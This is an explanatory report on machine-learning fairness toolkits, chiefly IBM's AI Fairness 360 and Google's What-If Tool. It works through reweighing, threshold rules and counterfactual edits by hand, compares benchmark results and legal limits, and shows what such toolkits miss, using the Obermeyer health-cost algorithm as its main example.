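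An organisation that relies on AIF360 should therefore expect to fix some problems itself, but the library has stayed active longer than many similar tools. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) found that 53% of open-source fairness projects become inactive within three years.

### What the user has to declare

AIF360 works on dataset objects, which hold each person's label, protected attributes and the features a model may use. Before the library can compare groups, the user must specify which columns of the raw data contain each of these. The user must also name the privileged value of each protected attribute, which marks the group that has historically had the advantage, and the favourable label, which is the outcome that benefits the person.

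Each declaration involves a judgement. In the experiments by Bellamy and colleagues, men are the privileged group in census data on income, but women are the privileged group in the COMPAS data, where the favourable label is "did not reoffend". Race in the COMPAS data has only two values, Caucasian and not Caucasian. If a model treated Black defendants harshly and Asian defendants leniently, the combined figure could hide both effects. Where age is divided can also affect the result. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) splits the borrowers in a German credit dataset at age 25 because earlier research had found that this cutoff produced the most discrimination.

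The user then has to choose a measure, decide how large a gap is acceptable, and pick a mitigation algorithm if the gap is too large. An early version of IBM's web demonstration overwhelmed even people familiar with AI by asking them to choose a dataset, one or two protected attributes and up to five measures. The designers cut the opening choice to one of three datasets and preset the rest. Someone using the library on their own data still has to make every choice.

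### Measures on data and on predictions

Some measures compare the labels in the data, so they need no model. On the census records, AIF360 gives a statistical parity difference of −0.1974 between women and men, which means the share of women earning more than $50,000 was about 20 percentage points lower. The library subtracts the privileged group's rate from the other group's, so a negative number indicates a disadvantage for the unprivileged group. It also divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's and calls the result "disparate impact". Unlike the impact ratio, this number can rise above 1 if the supposedly privileged group does worse.

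Other measures compare a model's predictions with the labels. AIF360 builds a confusion matrix for each group, calculates the usual error rates, and reports the difference or ratio between groups. Counting all 71 measures overstates their variety, because many are the same rate in another form and others describe accuracy or the distance between records. Friedler and colleagues found that the fairness measures they tested fell into two main clusters, one based on selection rates and one on error rates, and that measures within a cluster were closely correlated. They recommended reporting error rates by group plus one comparison of selection rates.

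A summary measure can also hide a problem. The average odds difference is the mean of two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. Suppose an employer's model selects qualified women 10 percentage points less often than qualified men, and unqualified women 10 percentage points more often than unqualified men. The two gaps cancel and the measure is zero, although the model is worse at judging women. AIF360 has another version that averages the absolute values of the gaps, so they can't cancel.

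### Reweighing, worked by hand

The nine original algorithms act before, during or after training. An organisation that can change its training data can use any of them, but one that has bought a finished model can usually change only the model's decisions.

| Stage | Algorithm | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Reweighing | How much each training record counts |
| Before training | Optimized preprocessing | Features and labels, with limits on how far a record may move |
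| Before training | Learning fair representations | Features, replaced by a code that obscures the protected attribute |
| Before training | Disparate impact remover | Feature values, with each group's internal ranking kept |
| During training | Adversarial debiasing | The training goal, through a second model that looks for the protected attribute |
| During training | Prejudice remover | The training goal, through a penalty for discrimination |
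| After training | Equalised-odds post-processing | Decisions, some of them reversed by lottery |
| After training | Calibrated equalised odds | Decisions, also by lottery, based on calibrated scores |
| After training | Reject-option classification | Decisions close to the cut-off |

Reweighing is the easiest to follow. It gives each record a weight that depends only on the person's group and label:

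weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is how often the combination would occur if group and label were independent, and the denominator is how often it occurs in the data. Combinations that are rarer than expected get a weight above 1.

Suppose an employer has records on 60 men and 40 women. It hired 36 of the men (60%) and 12 of the women (30%), for an overall hiring rate of 48%.

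| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 36 | 0.6 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.8 | 28.8 |
| Rejected men | 24 | 0.6 × 0.52 / 0.24 = 1.3 | 31.2 |
| Hired women | 12 | 0.4 × 0.48 / 0.12 = 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Rejected women | 28 | 0.4 × 0.52 / 0.28 ≈ 0.743 | 20.8 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 28.8 out of 60 for men and 19.2 out of 40 for women, or 48% for both. The records themselves haven't changed, but when a model trains on them, a mistake about a hired woman counts twice as much as a mistake about a hired man.

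Equal rates in the weighted data do not guarantee equal rates in the model's decisions. Suppose the employer had hired everyone who passed a certain test and rejected everyone who failed. The most accurate rule would then be to hire whoever passed, whatever the weights. A model that learns this rule will select 60% of men and 30% of women from a similar set of new applicants. Real data are seldom this clear-cut, but a weaker version of the effect occurs whenever the features that predict hiring are more common among men. Reweighing also does not correct false labels, so if a manager rejected a good candidate out of prejudice, the model still learns from that record as a rejection.

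Bellamy and colleagues give few exact results for reweighing. In one, the statistical parity difference between women and men went from −0.2021 to −0.0119 on census records held back from training. They calculated this from the weighted labels, not a model's predictions, so it confirms that the formula works as designed but doesn't show how a model trained on the weighted records would treat women.

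### Methods that act during and after training

Adversarial debiasing trains two models together. The predictor estimates the label from the features, and the adversary estimates the person's protected attribute from the predictor's output. If the predictor gives most men high scores and most women low ones, the adversary will often be right. In each round, training updates the adversary to identify sex more accurately, and updates the predictor to keep its label estimates accurate while making sex harder to identify from them. Training has succeeded if the adversary does no better than chance by the end. However, a weak adversary may miss a pattern that a stronger one would find, and the predictor loses accuracy if the groups' base rates really differ.

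Equalised-odds post-processing adjusts a trained model's decisions, aiming to give both groups the same true positive and false positive rates. It reverses some decisions at random, using one probability for positive decisions and another for negative decisions in each group. Linear programming, a standard way to minimise a quantity under constraints, finds the probabilities that equalise both rates with the fewest errors.

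The Amsterdam figures illustrate this, although the city chose reweighing instead. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the solution is to release about 5% of the flagged non-Dutch applicants and flag about 21% of the Dutch applicants whom the model had passed. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 41.7% and a true positive rate of 56.3%. Most of this equality comes from treating Dutch applicants worse. The city would investigate about 84 more sound Dutch applications, chosen at random, and only about 9 fewer sound non-Dutch ones.

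Reject-option classification changes only the decisions based on the model's least certain predictions. Suppose the cut-off for a job is a score of 0.5 and the user sets the uncertain band at 0.4 to 0.6. Inside the band, everyone in the unprivileged group gets the favourable decision and everyone in the privileged group gets the unfavourable one. If women are the unprivileged group, a woman who scores 0.42 gets the job and a man who scores 0.58 does not. A wider band can close a larger gap between the groups, but it overturns more of the model's decisions.

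### How well the methods work

Bellamy and colleagues tested all nine algorithms on three datasets that come with AIF360: 45,222 census records, 6,167 COMPAS records and 1,000 German credit records. They randomly split each dataset into training, validation and test sets 25 times, and charted the average results and their spread. On the census data, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing and optimized preprocessing improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. Reject-option classification improved fairness considerably but lost much more accuracy, and the two equalised-odds methods had little effect. The results for COMPAS were more mixed, and those for German credit varied far more between splits, as expected with only 1,000 people.

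Friedler and colleagues had found similar instability a few months earlier. They compared four methods, including the disparate impact remover and the prejudice remover, on five datasets with ten random splits each. No method was both the fairest and the most accurate on every dataset, and a single method's fairness could change greatly with the split. If a vendor reports one successful test of a mitigation, the result may be due to how the data was split.

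In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods, three of which are in AIF360, to see who gains and who loses. The averages below cover 32 tasks with one protected attribute each. "Selection" means receiving the favourable outcome.

| Method | Privileged group selected | Unprivileged group selected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 34.8% | 14.1 |
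| Adversarial debiasing | 46.2% | 35.4% | 10.8 |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | 46.5% | 39.2% | 7.3 |
| Reweighing | 44.6% | 38.5% | 6.1 |

Reweighing removed more than half, but not all, of the average gap. Adversarial debiasing narrowed the gap mostly by lowering the privileged group's rate. In 4 of the 32 tasks it also significantly reduced the unprivileged group's rate, which the other two methods in the table never did. Chen and colleagues call the overall pattern zero-sum, because gains for one group usually came with losses for the other. Some earlier studies of image and text models had worse results, with mitigation making the groups more equal by making results worse for everyone.

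The same researchers then applied the newest of the eight methods, MirrorFair, to the unprivileged group alone. That group gained, the privileged group lost nothing, and the overall selection rate was only about one percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone. This could suit a bank that can make a few more loans, but an employer with ten vacancies can't select an extra person without rejecting someone else.

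*Cascaded Debiasing* (2022) used AIF360 to test combinations of methods from different stages. According to a summary in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), the study covered 60 combinations on four datasets. Using several methods generally increased fairness and reduced accuracy, but adding another did not always do either. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on synthetic records with noise added to protect privacy, and found that reweighing reduced accuracy less than the other methods applied before training.

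Cruz and Hardt (2023) make the broadest challenge to this variety in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that earlier comparisons were often unfair to post-processing, because researchers applied it to a weaker underlying model than their own method used, or required it to equalise error rates exactly while their method only had to come close. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt take a model trained for fairness and choose a separate threshold for each group to maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call unprocessing, shows how good the model's scores are and lets them compare models on equal terms.

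The researchers trained 11,000 models on six datasets. In every case, taking the most accurate model and setting a different threshold for each group was at least as accurate as every other method at the same level of inequality in error rates. AIF360's version of learning fair representations could bring the error rates close together, but it greatly reduced accuracy. On three of the five main datasets, however, the most accurate underlying model came from a fairness method.

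This seems to conflict with the finding of Bellamy and colleagues that equalised-odds post-processing changed little. This may be partly because AIF360's version reverses finished decisions at random, whereas thresholds use the scores and so change decisions for the people nearest the cut-off. Cruz and Hardt also allow a small remaining gap, which can make randomisation unnecessary. Their result applies to tables of data and to equal error rates, and they take no position on whether error rates ought to be equal. Developers seem to prefer other approaches. Of the GitHub projects examined in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 17.2% used post-processing, 37.9% changed the data and 44.8% changed the training.

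### The datasets behind the results

Most of these comparisons reuse a few old datasets. The Adult census data come from 1994, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, which is not a decision anyone makes about a person. The German credit records date from 1973 to 1975. Cruz and Hardt refused to use them because there are so few and coding errors make it impossible to recover each borrower's sex accurately. Bellamy and colleagues had already used sex as a protected attribute in this dataset, and Chen and colleagues did so again in 2025. Any gap they measured between men and women, before or after mitigation, is therefore unreliable.

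Cruz and Hardt also avoided COMPAS, citing biased measurement and leakage, where the inputs give away part of the answer. They relied mainly on US census surveys from 2018, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records per task. Samples this large make results less dependent on how the data happen to be split, though they don't make the labels fair. A ranking based on Adult, COMPAS and German credit is weak evidence of how a method would perform on a present-day lender's or employer's data, so an organisation has to repeat the comparison on its own data.

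### Fairlearn and Aequitas

Two other open-source toolkits, Fairlearn and Aequitas, overlap with AIF360. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, also both measures and mitigates bias. Its best-known algorithm, exponentiated gradient reduction, trains a model repeatedly and each time increases the penalty for whichever fairness condition the last version broke. In Cruz and Hardt's tests, it was among the best of the methods that act during training, but it took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. AIF360 adopted this algorithm and one other from Fairlearn in March 2021, according to SourceForge's *AIF360 v0.4.0 Release Notes* (2021), so LF AI's count of ten algorithms for AIF360 is probably too low. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, is closer to a pure audit tool, which may be all that an outside auditor who cannot retrain the model needs. In 2018 it only measured bias,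 through a Python library and a website where policymakers could upload data without programming, and it included a "fairness tree" of questions to help them choose a measure. Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, still classes it as an analysis tool.

### Legal risk

Using a protected attribute to measure a disparity is different from using it to decide what happens to someone. Reweighing and adversarial debiasing need the attribute only during training, so the finished model can work without an applicant's sex as an input. Equalised-odds post-processing, reject-option classification and separate thresholds need it at decision time, so two people with the same score can get different results because they belong to different groups.

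In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city of New Haven had discriminated by race when it discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. Under European Union law, deciding against someone because of their sex or ethnic origin is direct discrimination, with limited exceptions for positive action.

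It is less clear how far such rules restrict adjustments made during training. In US hiring, at least, the separate thresholds that performed best in Cruz and Hardt's tests are among the methods an employer would find hardest to defend in court.

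## What does the What-If Tool let a user see?

The What-If Tool, from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), displays a trained model's results on screen. A user can click on one person's record, change it and see how the score changes. Google released the tool in September 2018, the same month as AI Fairness 360, whose users write code and get back numbers. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, 2018) presented it as a way for people who don't program to help examine a model.

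The user supplies a trained model and a sample of data, and the tool needs only black-box access to the model. The model can sort cases into two or more classes or predict a number, and the data can be tables, text or images. When the tool runs inside TensorBoard, the dashboard for Google's TensorFlow machine-learning software, both the model and the data must be in TensorFlow's own formats, according to TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard*. In a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, the tool accepts any model that a Python function can query. The demonstrations in Google PAIR's *Take the What-If Tool for a spin!* include models built with three other software libraries.

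Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) estimated in *The What-If Tool* that an ordinary laptop could handle about 100,000 table rows or 2,000 small images. The main display keeps the data in the computer's memory, which limits the size of the dataset but means that users don't have to send sensitive records to a remote server.

### A session with the census model

The tool's official demonstration, Google PAIR's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data*, uses the 1994 census records that also appear in most tests of AI Fairness 360. A simple linear model, trained on about 30,000 people, scores each person from 0 to 1 on how likely they are to earn more than $50,000. The user loads 5,000 other records into the tool to examine the model.

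Each person first appears as a dot, blue if the model predicts a high income and red if it predicts a low one. The user can rearrange the dots by any feature. With years of education on the horizontal axis, blue dots become more common towards the right. A separate tab charts how each feature is distributed. More than 3,300 of the 5,000 people are men and more than 4,200 are white. Most come from the United States and the rest come from 40 other countries, so results for most of those countries will depend on very few people.

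The charts show only the loaded data, so a user has to know which groups should be in it. Wexler and colleagues mention a US government study of face analysis that used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, although none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. A chart of the locations would have helped a reader notice the gap, but it would not have included an empty bar for each missing region.

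Next, the user picks a dot near the border between red and blue. In the demonstration, the dot represents a 42-year-old with a score of 0.472, just under the default threshold of 0.5. Changing the age to 48 and rerunning the model raises the score to 0.510, which changes the prediction to high income.

The user can also ask for the nearest counterfactual, which is the most similar person in the data for whom the model predicted the other outcome. For the 42-year-old, this is someone slightly older in a different occupation and otherwise identical. To measure similarity, the tool calculates a distance for each feature:

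- for a number, the difference between the two people divided by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies in the data
- for a category, 0 if the two people match, and otherwise the probability that two records picked at random would match

By default it adds these up (the L1 distance). The alternative, L2, is the square root of the sum of their squares.

The rule for categories affects which person the tool finds. About 66% of the people are men and 34% are women, so two random records have the same sex with probability 0.66² + 0.34², or 0.55, and a difference in sex adds 0.55 to the distance. About 84% of the people are white, so a difference in race adds at least 0.84², or 0.71. If there were 14 equally common occupations, a difference in occupation would add 1/14, or 0.07. The nearest counterfactual is therefore more likely to differ in occupation than in race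 or sex, even when a change in any of them would flip the prediction. In a notebook, users can use their own distance measure, according to Google PAIR's *What-If Tool*.

### Partial dependence plots

Instead of trying one age at a time, the user can open a partial dependence plot, which shows the score as a single feature varies and everything else about the person stays the same. For a numerical feature, the tool tries ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. A global version does this for all n people and averages the scores:

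average score at value v = (1/n) × Σ f(record i with the feature set to v)

In the census demonstration, the model's score rises steadily with age up to 72. Real incomes tend to fall at retirement, but a simple linear model cannot represent a rise followed by a fall.

Wexler and colleagues used these plots to explain a strange result from a second model, a neural network trained on the same task. One person had a capital gain of $3,411 and a score of 0.336. Raising the gain to $20,000 lifted the score to 0.991, as expected. Yet the person's nearest counterfactual, who was predicted to have a high income, had no capital gain at all. The plot showed that the network had learned to associate small gains with low incomes, large gains with high incomes, and zero with neither, since about 90% of people reported zero. Capital gains in the data go up to about $100,000, so the ten values plotted by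 default are about $11,000 apart and can miss a dip near $3,411. A user may have to narrow the range to see it.

The averages can also include the model's scores for people who could not exist. For example, setting everyone's age to 17 produces 17-year-olds with doctorates, and their scores count as much as any others.

### Thresholds and fairness rules

If the user says which column holds the true outcome, the tool adds a confusion matrix and a chart of the true and false positive rates at every threshold. It can split these by one feature or by two together, such as sex and race. At the default threshold, the census model is wrong about 18% of the time.

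The user can then enter a cost ratio, r, which is how many times worse a false positive is than a false negative. For a lock that opens when it recognises a face, Google PAIR suggests a ratio of 3, since letting in a stranger is worse than making the owner try again. For an early medical screening test, it suggests 0.25.

If a score p is a person's true probability of having a high income, predicting "high" has an expected cost of r(1 − p) and predicting "low" has an expected cost of p. Predicting "high" therefore has the lower expected cost when p is above r / (1 + r), which is 0.5 for a cost ratio r of 1 and 0.67 for a ratio of 2. The tool instead finds the threshold with the lowest total cost on the loaded records, which was 0.4 for a ratio of 1 and 0.77 for a ratio of 2. The thresholds may differ because the model's scores aren't true probabilities or because of chance variation in the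 5,000 records. Google PAIR recommends checking a threshold on a larger test set before using it.

Five buttons set thresholds according to different ideas of fairness.

| Rule | Thresholds the tool looks for |
|---|---|
| Single threshold | One for everyone, with the lowest total cost |
| Group thresholds | One for each group, with the lowest cost in that group |
| Demographic parity | Equal selection rates |
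| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates |
| Equal accuracy | Equal shares of correct predictions |

Wexler and colleagues word the equal opportunity rule as though it applied to people the model selects, which would make it a rule about precision. The table instead follows *Playing with AI Fairness* by Weinberger, who was PAIR's writer in residence. He describes the rule as approving the same percentage of good risks among men and women.

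Google PAIR shows the effect of demographic parity by imagining a lender that uses the income model to approve loans. The numbers of people below come from applying Google PAIR's percentages to an assumed 3,300 men and 1,700 women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved before | 28% (about 920) | 10% (about 170) |
| New threshold | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Approved after | 16% (about 530) | 16% (about 270) |

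About 400 fewer men and 100 more women get loans. A man who scores 0.75 is refused, while a woman who scores 0.15 is approved. The model also wrongly refuses more high-income men and wrongly approves more low-income women.

The lender also makes about 300 fewer loans in total, which parity does not require. The tool tries a hundred thresholds for one group, finds the threshold for the other group that best matches each selection rate, and keeps the pair with the lowest cost of errors. The search does not hold the number of loans constant. A lender that wanted parity without making fewer loans could move the sliders by hand until it approved about 22% of each group. Either way, it would use a different threshold for each sex, which US law forbids in employment tests.

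### What users found

In one of Wexler and colleagues' three case studies, a machine-learning researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 test records and a model already in use into the tool. The partial dependence plot for a feature that should have mattered was flat for every record the researcher looked at. A bug that nobody had noticed had kept the feature from reaching the model after it was deployed.

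In another case, a software engineer compared two models that predicted a patient's health measurement from an earlier one. The first model's predictions were almost always higher. The engineer plotted the training data and found that the code preparing it had swapped the first and last measurements. The usual error figures had looked reasonable because the test data contained the same mistake.

The only case about fairness came from MIT students, who used Boston police records of more than 150,000 stops between 2011 and 2015. They trained a linear model to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person they had stopped. Apart from the date and time, the nearest counterfactual often differed from the original record only in the officer. The students concluded that the officer mattered more than age, gender or race, which they had not expected. When they compared racial groups using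 the equal opportunity criterion, they found that the model put Asian people at a significant disadvantage and Black people at a slight one.

The distance formula weakens the comparison between officer and race. Two random stops seldom involve the same officer, so if the tool treated the officer as a category, changing the officer added almost nothing to the distance. The search would then have tended to return records with a different officer, even if a change of race would also have flipped the prediction. The comparison does show that changing the officer could change the model's prediction, which is a good reason to examine individual officers' records. The data also cover only people the police had already stopped, so the model cannot reveal bias in whom they chose to stop.

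The tool's developers chose these successes and did not compare the tool with other methods. Still, they are convincing examples of how looking at individual records can suggest a hypothesis that summary figures would not. In the two company cases, the users then confirmed their suspicions in the code.

The What-If Tool's designers originally intended it for journalists, activists and civil society groups, but found that it requires a trained model and a dataset, which mostly limited it to people with some machine-learning experience. Once a colleague has set it up, though, a caseworker or lawyer can explore the model without writing code.

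### Changing the sex or race field

The editor lets a user change the entry in a record's sex field and see how the model would score the otherwise identical record. This is narrower than the question Wexler and colleagues suggest using it for, which is whether a woman would have got a loan "if she were male instead of female".

If the model does not use the field a user edits, the score cannot change. Amsterdam's Smart Check did not use nationality, so editing that field would have had no effect, yet the model flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often than Dutch ones.

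Editing a person's sex doesn't show whether men and women get equal scores on average, because the edit leaves unchanged other features that can differ between the groups. Weinberger notes that women's work histories have more gaps, for example because of maternity leave. Suppose a lender starts everyone at 70 points and deducts 10 for each career break, and that men average 0.5 breaks and women 1.5. Men then average 65 points and women 55, but changing a woman's sex to male doesn't change her score. If the lender adds 10 points for women to make up for this, the averages are equal, but the same edit lowers a woman's score by 10 points.

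An edited record may also resemble nobody in the data. The census records include a field for family relationship, with values like "husband" and "wife". Changing only the sex in a married man's record produces a female "husband". The model will still score this record, but it was trained on few or no such records, so the score is weak evidence of how it treats real women.

Wexler and colleagues warn that their use of "counterfactual" differs from that of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causation. In Pearl's sense, asking what would have happened if a woman had been a man means also changing whatever her sex had influenced, such as her work history. If X stands for her other features and X′ for what they would have been had she been a man, the two calculations are:

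edit in the tool: f(male, X) − f(female, X)

causal counterfactual: f(male, X′) − f(female, X)

They are guaranteed to agree only if X′ equals X, meaning that her sex affected none of the other features the model uses. This is rarely plausible for income, employment or criminal records. Calculating X′ requires a causal model of how sex influences each feature. The tool does not have one, and people may reasonably dispute any such model.

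The edit is a valid test of a narrower claim, that the model treats two people differently when they differ only in the sex field. Correspondence tests make a similar comparison by swapping the name on a CV. If the record could plausibly exist, any change in score proves that the model uses the field directly, which may be enough to raise a legal problem. Holding the other features fixed is fair only if the lender is entitled to consider them. If penalising career breaks is itself unfair, an auditor also has to compare outcomes between groups.

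### Maintenance and successors

Google has largely stopped developing the What-If Tool. The latest version, 1.8.1, dates from 12 October 2021 according to RepositoryStats, and the package's download page, Google PAIR's *What-If Tool notebook widget*, still listed it as the newest in November 2026. In November 2022, a developer told a user on the project's forum, Google Groups' *What-If Tool*, that the team had no plans to add features like the one requested, though SourcePulse's *what-if-tool* shows a change to the code in about September 2026.

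TensorBoard no longer opens the What-If Tool. TensorBoard's *Releases* describes the tool as "unsupported" and says that version 2.12.3 redirects users to the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) to avoid compatibility errors. TensorFlow's guide still explains how to open the What-If Tool in TensorBoard.

Google launched LIT in 2020 as the Language Interpretability Tool, for models that process text. Like its predecessor, the What-If Tool, it lets users edit examples, compare models and measure performance by subgroup. It can also generate altered examples automatically and highlight which words most influenced a prediction. LIT now accepts tables and images, but its website, Google PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool*, describes this support as "preliminary" and recommends the What-If Tool for general-purpose models. Users who want a supported tool for tables may therefore be referred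 from each tool to the other.

LIT 1.3.1 came out on 20 December 2024, according to Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), and was still the newest version in November 2026. In *Prompt debugging with LIT*, Google now promotes LIT mainly for improving the instructions people give to language models.

Google's paid cloud service also offers bias measures for datasets and trained models, as Google Cloud's *Introduction to model evaluation for fairness* explains. But in March 2026 Google stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI, the part of the service that explains individual predictions, and it plans to shut that part down on 16 March 2027.

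## What do fairness toolkits miss?

AI Fairness 360 and the What-If Tool compare a model's output with a column that the user declares to be the true outcome, but neither can check whether that column records the right thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that the outcome column used in a US health programme recorded the wrong thing. The usual fairness measures would have done little to reveal the error.

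### A health algorithm with the wrong target

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems buy software to pick the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The study did not name the product, and eight of the top US health insurers declined to comment on the findings, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

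The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They linked the scores to insurance claims, which showed what each patient had cost, and to electronic health records, which showed how ill each patient was. They found the fault using the health records, because the diagnoses, blood pressure readings and laboratory results in them did not depend on spending.

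The algorithm did well when judged by cost, because Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

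The two results are consistent because the health system spent, on average, $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicted cost accurately therefore understated Black patients' illness. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

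Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of those the hospital automatically put forward, which made them about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to be put forward. An auditor using the four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates, would have calculated an impact ratio of 0.63 and wrongly named white patients as the disadvantaged group. Black patients needed a higher selection rate because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients.

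Error rates could have looked just as reassuring. The study did not publish a confusion matrix, but an invented example shows how. Suppose the software flags 100 of 1,000 white patients and 100 of 1,000 Black patients. In each group, 100 patients turn out to be expensive, including 60 whom the software flagged. Suppose also that 100 white patients and 150 Black patients are seriously ill, and that the software flagged 70 of those white patients and 80 of those Black patients.

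| Measure | White, cost label | Black, cost label | White, illness label | Black, illness label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 70% | 53% |
| False positive rate | 4.4% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

A toolkit would report no gap between Black and white patients if the label were cost, but using illness as the label shows that the same flags miss 47% of seriously ill Black patients and 30% of seriously ill white patients.

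To estimate the effect on the real programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swaps at the cut-off. They replaced white patients just above the line with sicker Black patients just below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the patients put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase indicates how large the disparity was, but it does not show what a better model would achieve, because the swaps relied on illnesses recorded in the year the score was supposed to predict. A real model would have to forecast those illnesses.

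The researchers also used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in their target, and looked at the top 3% of scores from each.

| Target | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
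| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The illness model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones. The programme's purpose was to find sick patients, though the health system also hoped to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, without any special fairness algorithm. Reweighing would probably have made the disparity worse. Black patients had a higher average cost than white patients, so high costs were probably more common among them, and the method would then have given high-cost Black patients less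 weight in training.

The new target, a count of diagnoses, is also a proxy, because someone who rarely sees a doctor receives fewer diagnoses. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients, so the count may still understate their illness. The laboratory results are useful as a separate check.

### The abstraction traps

Engineers often describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this habit, called abstraction, fails for fairness, because fairness is a property of a whole court or hiring process and not of the model inside it. Two of the five authors, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, had helped to invent the disparate impact remover in AI Fairness 360, so the criticism comes from people who had built such methods. They describe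 five traps:

- The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome, such as the judge who reads a risk score.
- The portability trap is moving a method to a setting with different rules and different ideas of fairness.
- The formalism trap is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness.
- The ripple effect trap is ignoring how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
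- The solutionism trap is never asking whether the problem needs technology.

Toolkits make it easy to fall into the portability trap, since their appeal is that the same few lines of code work on loans, parole and job applications. Choosing cost as a target was a similar mistake. An insurer may have good reasons to predict spending, but that prediction still doesn't measure need when a hospital uses it to allocate nurses.

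### Suspicion recorded as fact

The cost label at least accurately recorded money spent, but other labels, such as the arrest records used to judge COMPAS, record somebody's suspicion. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of police who are more likely to decide unfairly that people from minorities have broken their parole conditions.

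Suppose 200 of 1,000 parolees in each of two groups break their conditions, and officers wrongly record violations by another 100 parolees in one group. If a model reproduces the officers' records exactly, a toolkit that in turn compares it with those records will show no errors. But the model wrongly flags one in eight of the law-abiding parolees in that group and none in the other. The hospital researchers could compare costs with blood tests, but a parole office may have no independent record of who broke the rules.

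### People and groups outside the comparison

All the patients in the hospital study had insurance. People without insurance generate no claims and get no score, so they don't appear in the confusion matrix, however ill they are. Barcelona's employment data has the same problem because it is missing people over 55. An auditor can find such gaps only by comparing the dataset with an outside source, such as a census. A toolkit also cannot compare racial groups if nobody recorded race.

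Even when people are in the data, an audit can miss bias against them if it compares only broad groups. Suppose an employer shortlists 30% of Black women, 50% of Black men, 50% of white women and 30% of white men, with equal numbers of each applying. The rate is 40% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants, but the lowest rate for a combination of race and gender is only 0.6 times the highest. Most toolkits can compare combined groups if the user asks, but the groups soon become too small to measure as attributes are added. Seven attributes with three values each produce 2,187 combinations, which leaves fewer than five people per combination, on average, in a dataset of 10,000. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of Black and white patients could not cover combined identities.

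### What staff do with a score

A developer might promise that a risk tool will keep racial disparity below a certain level if courts use its recommended thresholds. Selbst and colleagues point out that judges often depart from the recommendations, so the promise may not hold. For example, a tool might recommend detaining 30% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants. If judges release half of the white defendants recommended for detention but only a quarter of the Black ones, they detain 15% of white defendants and 22.5% of Black defendants. An audit of only the tool's recommendations would miss this gap.

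In the hospital study, 19.2% of patients enrolled in the programme were Black. Choosing patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. That may overstate the doctors' effect, since the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant.

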